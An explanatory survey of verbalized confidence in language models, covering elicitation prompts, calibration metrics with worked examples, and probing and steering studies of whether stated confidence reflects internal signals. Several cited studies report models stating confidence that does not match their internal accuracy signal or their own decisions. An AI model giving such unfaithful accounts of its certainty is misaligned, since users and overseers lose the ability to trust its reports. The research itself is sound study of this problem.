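# Verbalized confidence in large language models: how it is elicited, and why phrases such as "very confident" are hard to turn into numbers

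## What verbalized confidence is and how it is scored

Verbalized confidence is the degree of certainty that a language model (a program that generates text piece by piece) expresses about its own answer, as a number or a phrase in its output. People use it to decide which answers to rely on, which to check and which to pass to an expert. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, counted 53 papers on the subject since 2022, most of which covered only numerical confidence.

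Suppose a model is asked "In which city does Interpol have its headquarters?" and correctly answers "Lyon". When asked how sure it is, it might write "85%", which is numerical confidence, or "very confident", which is a confidence phrase. The prompt and procedure used to ask for either one are called elicitation. A model can also answer the original question with "I think it is Lyon". The words "I think" are a confidence phrase too, but this report calls them unprompted hedging because nobody asked the model how sure it was.

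Hedges are easy to collect because they are already part of the answer, but a model may hardly ever produce them. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer, so a reader could infer almost nothing from the absence of a hedge.

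Declining to answer, or abstention, is related to verbalized confidence. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares it with numerical scores and hedging words, and criticizes earlier work for treating abstention as a separate issue while grouping numbers and words together. Scoring does provide a practical reason to treat abstention separately, because a reply without an answer can't be marked right or wrong.

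### Four quantities that all pass for confidence

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) gave an early precise definition of the idea in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They called this "verbalized probability" and defined it as uncertainty about a claim, expressed in natural language. They distinguished it from uncertainty about tokens, the word pieces from which a model builds its text. They point out that someone who says a vaccine is likely to work is expressing confidence in the vaccine, not in the word "vaccine".

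Token probability is the quantity they were contrasting it with. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product over its *T* tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the model puts 0.5 on "Lyon", 0.3 on "It is in Lyon", 0.1 on "Lyon, France" and the last 0.1 on other cities. No single wording gets more than 0.5, although the model puts 0.9 on the same claim. Adding up the paraphrases works for a city name. For a complicated claim, as Lin and colleagues note, there are too many paraphrases and it is too hard to say which wordings count. Token probabilities can also overstate confidence in a claim. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false sentence in which every word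 follows naturally from the words before it.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) offers a way around the paraphrase problem. The researchers had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its own answer as the "proposed answer" and asked whether that answer was (A) True or (B) False. The model's confidence, called P(True), is the probability it assigns to option (A). P(True) measures confidence in the claim, because the model is judging a given answer, but researchers still read it from the token probabilities and not from anything the model writes. In their models of up to 52 billion parameters, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50% when the prompt had no worked examples, and its calibration improved when examples were added.

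Agreement among repeated samples needs no probabilities at all. The researcher puts the same question to the model *M* times, with some randomness in the generation, and counts how often the new answers match the original one. In the notation of Xiong and colleagues, slightly simplified:

$$C_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}_i = y\}$$

If eight of ten sampled answers are "Lyon", the confidence score is 0.8. For longer answers, someone also has to decide when two texts count as the same answer. A model that makes the same mistake all ten times gets a score of 1.0.

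For the Interpol question, a model could write "95%", assign a probability of 0.5 to the bare word "Lyon" and 0.9 to "True", and produce Lyon in eight of ten samples, and all four measurements could be correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that any evaluation of confidence should therefore name the signal it tests. From here on, "confidence" alone means verbalized confidence.

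### Why researchers ask the model

The simplest reason to ask a model for its confidence is that the method needs only a text reply, while token probabilities are often unavailable. Xiong and colleagues wrote in 2023 that companies offered models such as GPT-4 through interfaces that returned text but no token probabilities. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) still describes methods that use only the visible output as often "the only feasible option" for commercial systems. Even where token probabilities are available, they may not cover the whole system. Lin and colleagues mention models that call on outside sources of information, for which nobody can compute the likelihood of the final text.

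The other reason is that verbalized confidence takes less computation than sampling. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) observe in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* that a stated confidence adds a few tokens to the output, however long the answer is, whereas every extra sample means generating another full response. Wang and Zhang used five samples per question for the sampling methods in their comparison. At that rate, sampling a long report takes about five times as much computation as generating it once.

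Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also argue for studying verbalized confidence because people who read a chatbot's answer, and programs that act on it, generally see only the text, so that is where miscalibration causes harm. They add a reservation that seems right, which is that one cannot tell from a bad score whether the model lacked any internal signal of its uncertainty or had one and put it badly into words.

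### Calibration and expected calibration error

Scoring takes two inputs for each answer *i*: a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and a mark $r_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration is agreement between the two over many answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

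So of 100 answers given a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. This condition applies to groups of answers, so whether a single answer is right or wrong can't show that the 0.8 was wrong.

A finite set of answers cannot settle the condition for every possible *p*, so in practice researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

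$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N} \left| \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin *m* and *N* the total. Imagine ten answers, seven of them right, for which a model stated 95%, 80% or 60%. (Ten is far too few for a real evaluation, but it keeps the arithmetic short.)

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
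| 95% | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.16. Nearly all of it comes from the answers given with 80% confidence, half of which were wrong.

ECE depends on how the bins are drawn. Guo and colleagues divide the scale into intervals of equal width, and ten such intervals keep the three rows of the table separate. If a single bin holds all ten answers, the average confidence is 0.82 and the accuracy is 0.70. ECE then drops to 0.12 because the slight underconfidence at 95% cancels some of the overconfidence below it. Kadavath and colleagues instead put an equal number of predictions into each bin. With two bins of five, one of the four answers at 80% has to join the answers at 95%. ECE is 0.20 if that answer is right and 0.12 if it is wrong, so the order of rows in a data file can change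 the score. Such ties are common with verbalized confidence because models tend to repeat a few round numbers. Yang and colleagues used 20 bins and Wang and Zhang used 10, so comparing ECE values from two papers requires checking how each paper drew its bins.

The best-known early result in favour of asking models for their confidence nonetheless relies on ECE. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, all fine-tuned on human feedback, and found that stated confidences were typically better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often with half the ECE. But *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that reached roughly the opposite conclusion, that stated confidence is less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. Yang and colleagues suspect that much of the disagreement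 in the literature comes from differences in how researchers word the request.

### The Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - r_i)^2$$

In the example, each of the four right answers at 95% contributes 0.05² = 0.0025. At 80%, there are two right answers, which contribute 0.04 each, and two wrong ones, which contribute 0.64 each. At 60%, there is one right answer, which contributes 0.16, and one wrong one, which contributes 0.36. The sum is 0.01 + 1.36 + 0.52 = 1.89, and dividing by the ten answers gives 0.189. A model that always states 50% scores 0.25 whether its answers are right or wrong. The two wrong answers at 80% account for 1.28 of the 1.89 because squaring penalizes confident errors heavily.

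The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. It combines calibration with how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, so even a perfectly calibrated model usually scores above zero.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the separation alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

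$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{right}} \; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wrong}} \left( \mathbb{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{1}[c_i = c_j] \right)$$

Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Each of the two wrong answers at 80% has lower confidence than four right answers, the same confidence as two and higher confidence than one. The wrong answer at 60% has lower confidence than six right answers and the same confidence as one. The right answer therefore has the higher confidence in 14 pairs and the lower in 2, and the other 5 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (14 + 2.5) / 21, or 0.79. A value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and random confidences give 0.5 on average.

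Half credit for ties is easy to overlook. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense print the definition with a strict "greater than", which gives ties no credit. Applied literally to these ten answers, that definition gives 14/21, or 0.67. Verbalized confidence produces so many ties that a difference of this size could reverse a ranking of methods.

Xiong and colleagues compared methods that use only a model's text with methods that use its internals, and called the gap between them narrow, giving AUROC values of 0.522 and 0.605 as an example. An AUROC of 0.522 is barely better than the 0.5 expected from chance, so on that figure, the confidences of those 2023 models gave almost no help in picking out the wrong answers.

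### A model that always says 70%

Suppose another model gives the same ten answers, seven of them right, and states 70% confidence in each. All ten fall into one bin with confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.70, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. All 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5.

| Stated confidence | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
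| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95%, 80% or 60% | 0.16 | 0.189 | 0.79 |
| Always 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |

The constant model has a perfect ECE, but it is less useful than the model with varied confidences to anyone who has to act on the answers. A user who checked every answer that the varied model gave with confidence below 95% would make six checks and catch all three errors, while the constant model gives no reason to check one answer before another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use the same constant 0.7 to show that calibration is a property of a population of answers. Yang and colleagues call such an estimator perfectly calibrated but "barely informative", so they also report how many distinct values a model states and how widely the values spread.

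AUROC has the opposite limitation, because it measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones and ignores calibration. If the model had written 9%, 8% and 6% in place of 95%, 80% and 60%, its AUROC would still be 0.79, even though it would be claiming to be nearly always wrong while being right seven times in ten. Wang and Zhang therefore treat ranking and calibration as separate requirements and report AUROC, ECE and the Brier score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in developers' public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they describe the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

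### What the scores require of a reply

ECE and the Brier score are both calculated from the difference between confidence and correctness, so they require numerical confidence. To score phrases such as "very confident", a researcher must first choose a number for each phrase, and the score then depends on that choice as well as on the model.

AUROC needs less information, because it uses only the order of the confidences. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) prompts a model to pick one of ten phrases, which run from "No chance" to "Almost certain" in steps of ten percentage points. If the ten answers in the example had used "Almost certain", "Very good chance" and "Better than even" from that list instead of 95%, 80% and 60%, AUROC would still have been 0.79, without anyone assigning numbers to the phrases. This works because the prompt fixes the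 order of the phrases. When models choose their own words, they may call one answer "pretty sure" and another "fairly confident", and someone has to decide which ranks higher before AUROC can be calculated.

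## Whether a stated confidence reports anything inside the model

When a person says "I'm 85% sure", listeners usually take the number as a report of how sure the person is. To read a model's "85%" in the same way, one has to accept three premises:

1. The model has an internal signal that tracks whether its answers are correct.
2. The model computes the stated value from that signal.
3. Little else moves the stated value.

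A stated confidence can report an internal signal only if the signal exists and the model uses it to produce the stated value. If the value comes from somewhere else, it may match the signal without reporting it. If the value also depends on many other things, a reader can't tell how much of an "85%" depends on the signal. ECE and AUROC can't test whether these conditions hold, because they only compare stated values with the grades for the answers. Researchers therefore use open-weight models, whose parameters are public, and read or change their activations, the numbers a model computes for each token in each layer.

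### A signal that tracks correctness

A linear probe is a simple statistical model that predicts something, such as whether an answer is right, from a weighted sum of a language model's activations. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one on Qwen2.5-7B, using prompts that asked questions without mentioning confidence. The probe used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer. Its output had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's accuracy on each question, measured over 50 runs.

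Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, compared probes with stated confidence on the same 1,000 trivia questions. Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 for predicting correctness, close to chance. Six probes, which differed in the layer and token they used, scored between 0.619 and 0.837, so the stated confidence left out most of the information about correctness in the model's activations.

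Those probe scores may overstate the signal's strength, because most of the trivia questions were either easy or too hard for such a small model. On a separate set of 2,000 questions from the same source, the model was right in all ten samples or wrong in all ten for 84.6% of the questions. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, got only 0.66 from a probe on a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, using a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The models tested have a signal that tracks correctness, but its strength depends heavily on the questions.

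A successful probe shows only that the researcher's classifier can use the information. To find out whether the model uses it when stating its confidence, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the stated value changes.

### How the model arrives at the stated value

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, did this in detail with Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a trivia question with its own earlier answer, then asked it to choose a confidence phrase from an ordered list. The two tokens that mattered were the line break right after the answer and the colon right before the stated confidence. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on the later request for a confidence phrase. If changing those activations changes the stated confidence, the model must have formed some assessment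 of the answer before it reached the request.

They began with steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations. The vector they used separates high-confidence from low-confidence replies. Steering at the line break moved the stated confidence up or down, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon also worked, but in later layers (30 to 35), which suggests that the information moves from the line break to the colon. Steering had no effect at the token just before the answer or at the token right after the line break, which served as a control.

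Next they scrambled the answer by replacing its tokens with averages from other questions, and the stated confidence fell to the lowest phrase on the list. When they restored the original activations only at the line break, part of the confidence came back even though the answer was still scrambled. Restoring the activations at the control token brought back essentially none.

The line break might store only the answer, so they also swapped its activations between questions. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence on a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions of similar confidence had much smaller effects. This experiment is the most persuasive because it changed only the activations and kept the question and answer the same.

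A last experiment cut connections between tokens, using a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Cutting the colon's connection to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than cutting its connection to the control token. Cutting its connection to the line break changed about 21%. This modest difference disappeared with the longer prompt. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that the hundred or more tokens in between carried the information by other routes. The main pattern held in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model that writes out a chain of thought before answering.

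Together these experiments are good evidence that the stated value comes from an internal state that the model forms as it finishes its answer. What that state represents is less clear. Kumaran and colleagues found that six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%, so stated confidence reflects more than token probabilities. Even so, it predicted correctness slightly less well than the answer's average token probability did on these questions, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

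*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* supports the idea of a common internal source. In Gemma 3 27B, activations just before a multiple-choice answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in confidence based on token probabilities. Activations at the end of the question, before the model had read the options, explained almost none of either. The researchers conclude that both measures are partial readouts of a richer internal state. The informative token in this study comes just before the answer, a position where Kumaran and colleagues found that steering had no effect. The results may differ because a model taking a multiple-choice test has already read every candidate answer by that point.

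The same researchers also steered Gemma while it had the option of not answering. It abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when steered most strongly towards high confidence. This is strong evidence that something like confidence controls abstention, but weaker evidence about stated confidence. The researchers built the steering vector from token probabilities, including the probability of the abstain option itself, so some effect on abstention was to be expected.

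### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

If a model computed its stated confidence from its accuracy signal, one might expect probes for the two to rely on similar patterns of activation. Miao and Ungar compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B the similarity was below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence well but doesn't use it.

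A cosine near zero is weaker evidence than it may seem, because almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions, and two different probes can predict related things. To address this, Miao and Ungar compared groups of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the groups was 76.0° to 79.6°, depending on the layer, compared with 79.1° for random groups, so any overlap is slight.

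Their result may be compatible with the line-break experiments, because the two teams asked for confidence at different moments. Miao and Ungar told the model to rate its chances without solving the problem, whereas Kumaran and colleagues had it rate an existing answer. A model could use its accuracy signal poorly when predicting its own success but better when judging a finished answer.

Miao and Ungar also tried a prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution. With this prompt, the directions for confidence and accuracy went from weakly aligned (similarity of up to 0.26) to opposed (as low as −0.63). They call this "reasoning contamination" and attribute it to interference from problem-solving. That explanation looks doubtful, because their prompt asked for the rating first and they took activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The request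 for a solution seems to have been enough to cause the change.

Their practical result is easier to accept. They used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question, then steered the stated confidence towards it. ECE on a set of mathematics problems fell from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B, from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. All three models are small, and the method averages 50 stated values per question, but the gain could only come from information that was in the models and missing from their replies.

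### Confidence as readiness to commit

In the single-author study, Kumaran proposes that stated confidence reports an internal state that is closer to the model's readiness to stand by its answer than to the chance that the answer is right. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its own answer again and chose either to commit to it or to reply "I don't know". Kumaran calculated two AUROCs from the same ratings, one for predicting whether the answer was right and one for whether the model would commit. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the AUROC for commitment was higher by 0.16 on average. When confidence was based on token probabilities instead, the two AUROCs did not reliably differ.

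That gap could also appear if a model's stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness. If the model abstained whenever the estimate was low, the estimate would predict abstention almost perfectly but correctness only roughly. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict and tested whether the remainder predicted commitment and correctness. In the four non-reasoning models, it still predicted commitment, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, about chance. If stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would have been noise and predicted neither.

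The test is weaker for the four reasoning models because it relies on token probabilities to capture the evidence for the answer, and much of these models' uncertainty lies in the chain of thought. In four of the seven available comparisons, their stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did.

Evidence from activations also supports this. Right after Gemma 4 31B answered, and before it had seen any mention of abstaining, a probe had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later commit to its answer, compared with 0.66 for correctness. The two probes' directions were almost exactly at right angles. This suggests that stated confidence does come from an internal state, but that the state is at least partly something other than an estimate of correctness. Kumaran claims only that stated confidence carries more information about what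 the model will do next than about whether its answer is correct.

### Other things that move the stated value

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for parts of the network that raise stated confidence when the answer is wrong. They worked mainly with two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. For each wrong answer, they made a copy of the conversation with the correct answer in its place, and measured how strongly the model favoured high confidence ratings over low ones in each version. They then focused on cases where the model was much more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one.

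In those cases, removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. The components involved were much the same across all three question sets. They raise confidence in wrong answers, which counts against the premise that little besides the correctness signal moves the stated value.

It is less clear what the components respond to. Replacing a wrong answer with the correct one also replaces an answer the model chose with one it did not choose, so the components may be responding to how expected the answer is rather than to whether it is correct. If so, the model's preference for its own answers would inflate its confidence even without a circuit dedicated to overconfidence.

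Zhao and colleagues also replaced the outputs of the ten leading components with averages, and in Llama the ECE on one question set fell from 0.570 to 0.018. There is some reason for caution about this result. The new Brier score was 0.161, and a model that always stated 20% confidence and was right a fifth of the time would do about as well on both measures.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* documents the reverse problem, in which researchers raise a model's internal uncertainty and the number it states hardly changes. Qwen3-4B read short puzzles, such as one about a pencil in one of three boxes. When the clues did not show which box held the pencil, the model still expressed certainty in 14% of its worded answers. It failed to abstain in 27% of cases when abstaining was an option, and it gave the top rating, 5 out of 5, in 80% of cases when giving a rating.

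The researchers then identified 20 features (activation patterns that they could strengthen separately) that made the model write words such as "might". Strengthening these features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident wordings and turned 30 of 82 unwarranted answers into "I don't know", but it changed only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings. In those cases, the model had assigned the token "5" an average probability of 0.95, which left little room to shift the rating. Some of the ratings of 5 may have been reasonable, since a model can be certain that the clues don't settle the question. Still, the contrast shows that a stated number can stay the same while the internal state that drives hedging changes a great deal. Such saturation is common. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes stated values in uncalibrated models as concentrated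 on a few points of the scale.

### The view that models imitate human writers

A rival view is that a stated confidence imitates how people write. Models learn from text in which many people say how sure they are. These people tend to sound certain about capital cities and hesitant about the birthplaces of minor footballers, and a model trained to predict text can learn this pattern. Its "85%" would then be the number a writer would plausibly put after that question and answer, and would carry no special information about the model.

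Cacioli's training experiment shows how much stated confidence can depend on the examples a model learns from. Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state how often it got a question right over ten samples. The preregistered version left out questions whose most common answer was wrong, so nearly all the remaining examples had high confidence targets. The trained model gave near-maximum confidence 98.4% of the time, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When Cacioli put the omitted questions back, the AUROC rose to 0.774 on new questions, though the model almost always said "5%" or "95%". Training with the same targets shuffled at random among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.501.

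Imitation would produce the first and last of these results, since the model learned the typical number along with the format. The middle result shows that training can also connect the number to something that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli labels that result exploratory, and the training lowered the model's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points.

Finding a mechanism inside the model does not refute the imitation view, because imitation needs one too. The state that Kumaran and colleagues found at the line break could be an estimate of how sure a writer would sound about the answer. To tell the views apart, researchers have to check whether the stated confidence depends on facts about this particular model that nobody could work out from the text.

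One test would be to train a second model to predict, from the question and answer alone, whether the first model is right. If the first model's stated confidence predicted this no better than the second model did, there would be no reason to think the first model has special access to its own state. Another test would be to teach a model some obscure facts without giving it any examples of stated confidence. A model that only imitates how people express confidence should still sound hesitant about these facts, because people do, while a model that reports its own state should become more confident on those questions and no others.

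Existing experiments only partly answer whether stated confidence reports anything inside the model. Kumaran found that stated confidence still predicted commitment after controlling for question difficulty, so the model isn't just stating a habitual confidence level for each kind of question. But a model that only imitates expressions of confidence also reads the answer, and could be reacting to how plausible it looks.

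### Why good calibration does not settle the matter

Calibration cannot show which of the two views is right, because a model could be well calibrated by copying a well-calibrated speaker. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about capital cities and 40 of 100 about footballers' birthplaces. If it learned in training to write "90%" after any question about capitals and "40%" after any question about footballers, its stated confidence would match its accuracy on both sets without depending on anything about the individual answer.

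| Topic | Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital cities | 90% | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Footballers' birthplaces | 40% | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 90% or 40% | 130 | 70 | 0 | 0.77 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, and its overall AUROC of 0.77 would be respectable in any of the studies above. Within each topic, however, its confidence is constant, so it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Scoring confidence within groups of questions that look equally hard to an outsider is therefore more informative than a single overall score, although a good score within a group could still come from cues in the wording of the answers.

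Poor calibration is just as inconclusive, because calibration does not measure whether the stated value matches the model's internal estimate. A model might honestly report an internal estimate that is too high and still have a high expected calibration error (ECE).

### Whether models act on the confidence they state

Decisions offer a check that works without access to activations. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer cost *λ* points and abstaining scored zero. If a model's chance of being right is *c*, answering pays on average when

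$$c - \lambda(1 - c) \geq 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad c \geq \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

A model should answer only if its confidence is at least 50% when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, about 91% when it is 10 points and about 99% when it is 100. As the penalty grows, a model that acts on its stated confidence should abstain more often.

The stated confidence and abstention rates of the ten models in the study stayed almost flat across penalties from 0.1 to 100. The table gives results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The results are averaged over penalties of 10 or more, and the scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty.

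| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with it | Score from the model's own decisions | Score if the formula decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking mode | 0.761 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.772 | 27% | −0.842 | −0.185 |

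In the plainest case, GPT-5-nano stated about 50% confidence on average but kept answering when only confidence of 91% or more would have justified answering. Adding an instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding made a negligible difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions might fit some internal probability better than the stated one. The newest generation they tested includes Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025, so the result may not hold for later models.

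These findings seem to conflict with *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which found that stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even after controlling for token probabilities. Both results can hold, because stated confidence may predict which questions a model declines even if the penalty has little effect on how many it declines.

The instructions differed as well. In *Causal Evidence*, one prompt gave the model a confidence threshold rather than a penalty from which to derive it, and GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. If anything, it was too cautious. At a threshold of 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence, measured from token probabilities, was 80%. Gemma 3 27B barely adjusted to the threshold until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and picked the one that worked best.

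Instead of relying on the model's judgement, a developer can apply the formula to its stated confidence, as in the last column of the table. This improved the score of all ten models on these questions, but every score stayed below zero, the score a model would get by abstaining every time. The formula assumes that the stated values are well calibrated, but they were far too high on questions this hard.

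## How a model is asked for its confidence

Stated confidence also depends on the wording of the request. A user can ask for it in the same prompt as the question or afterwards, request one guess or several, allow reasoning or not, and choose any scale or list of phrases. For example, this short prompt settles all four choices: "Answer in as few words as you can, then give the probability (0.0 to 1.0) that your answer is correct."

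Differences in the prompt explain part of an early disagreement about calibration. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was fairly well calibrated, while Xiong and colleagues found that it was poorly calibrated and usually too high. Tian's team asked for a "best guess" and the probability that it was correct, from 0 to 1. Xiong's team asked for "your answer and your confidence in this answer", from 0 to 100. Yang and colleagues later ran both prompts on the same models and questions, and found that Tian's prompt produced better calibrated values, especially from the larger models.

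Yang and colleagues compared 17 prompts, many of which differed in only one respect, on 11 models from 2024 and ten sets of questions. For models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the most helpful change was to ask for "the probability that your answer is correct" instead of a "confidence score". Longer prompts made these models' confidence less reliable. Models of 32 billion parameters or more and OpenAI's GPT models did best with a prompt that combined the probability wording, a longer explanation of what the number should reflect and five worked examples. With that prompt, their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average.

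The worked examples probably helped by showing that low and middling values were acceptable. Yang and colleagues picked the five values by hand (47%, 89%, 77%, 24% and 8%) to cover the scale, and one example assigns 89% confidence to "Environment of Italy" as the name of a country. The prompt lowered the calibration error a good deal, but it only slightly improved how well the stated values separated right answers from wrong ones, because a model can't learn from such examples when to be unsure. The smallest model, Gemma 1.1 2B, often just repeated one of the five values, and the researchers had to discard those replies.

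### In the same reply or in a second turn

Asking for the answer and the confidence together takes only one request but can change the answer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity*, measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Baichuan2-13B-Chat got 54.8% right when asked only for the answer, 45.9% when also asked for its confidence as a number, and 30.9% when also asked for its confidence as a phrase.

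Stronger models lost less accuracy when asked for their confidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy was 59.0% when it gave its confidence as a number, 56.0% when it used a phrase, and 63.2% when it gave only an answer. For GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 81.3%, 78.8% and 80.3%. The answer-only figures for these two models come from the most common of ten sampled answers, which can raise accuracy by itself, so the request for confidence may have reduced accuracy even less than the figures suggest. All of these models are old, but running the same questions with and without the request is an easy way to check a new model for the problem.

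The alternative is to let the model answer, then ask in a second turn, "How likely is it that your answer is correct?" The answer is fixed by then, so the request can't affect accuracy. This method requires a second call to the model, and some evidence suggests that it makes calibration worse.

That evidence comes from Tian and colleagues, who tested gpt-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. For comparison, they scored confidence based on agreement among ten sampled answers. The table gives the ECE for gpt-3.5-turbo with this method and with several prompts.

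| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Same reply, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Same reply, two guesses | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| Same reply, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Second turn, one guess | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Second turn, two guesses | 0.047 | 0.169 | 0.395 |
| Second turn, four guesses | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 |

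Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average of squared gaps, so these values can be compared with each other but not with values from studies that average absolute gaps. (Taken literally, 0.234 would correspond to a typical gap of 48 percentage points.)

With one guess, the second turn was worse on all three question sets. With two or four guesses, it was worse on SciQ and TruthfulQA and about equal on TriviaQA. Tian and colleagues do not settle on a reason, and they tried the second turn only on gpt-3.5-turbo, so the result may not hold for current models.

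### One guess or several

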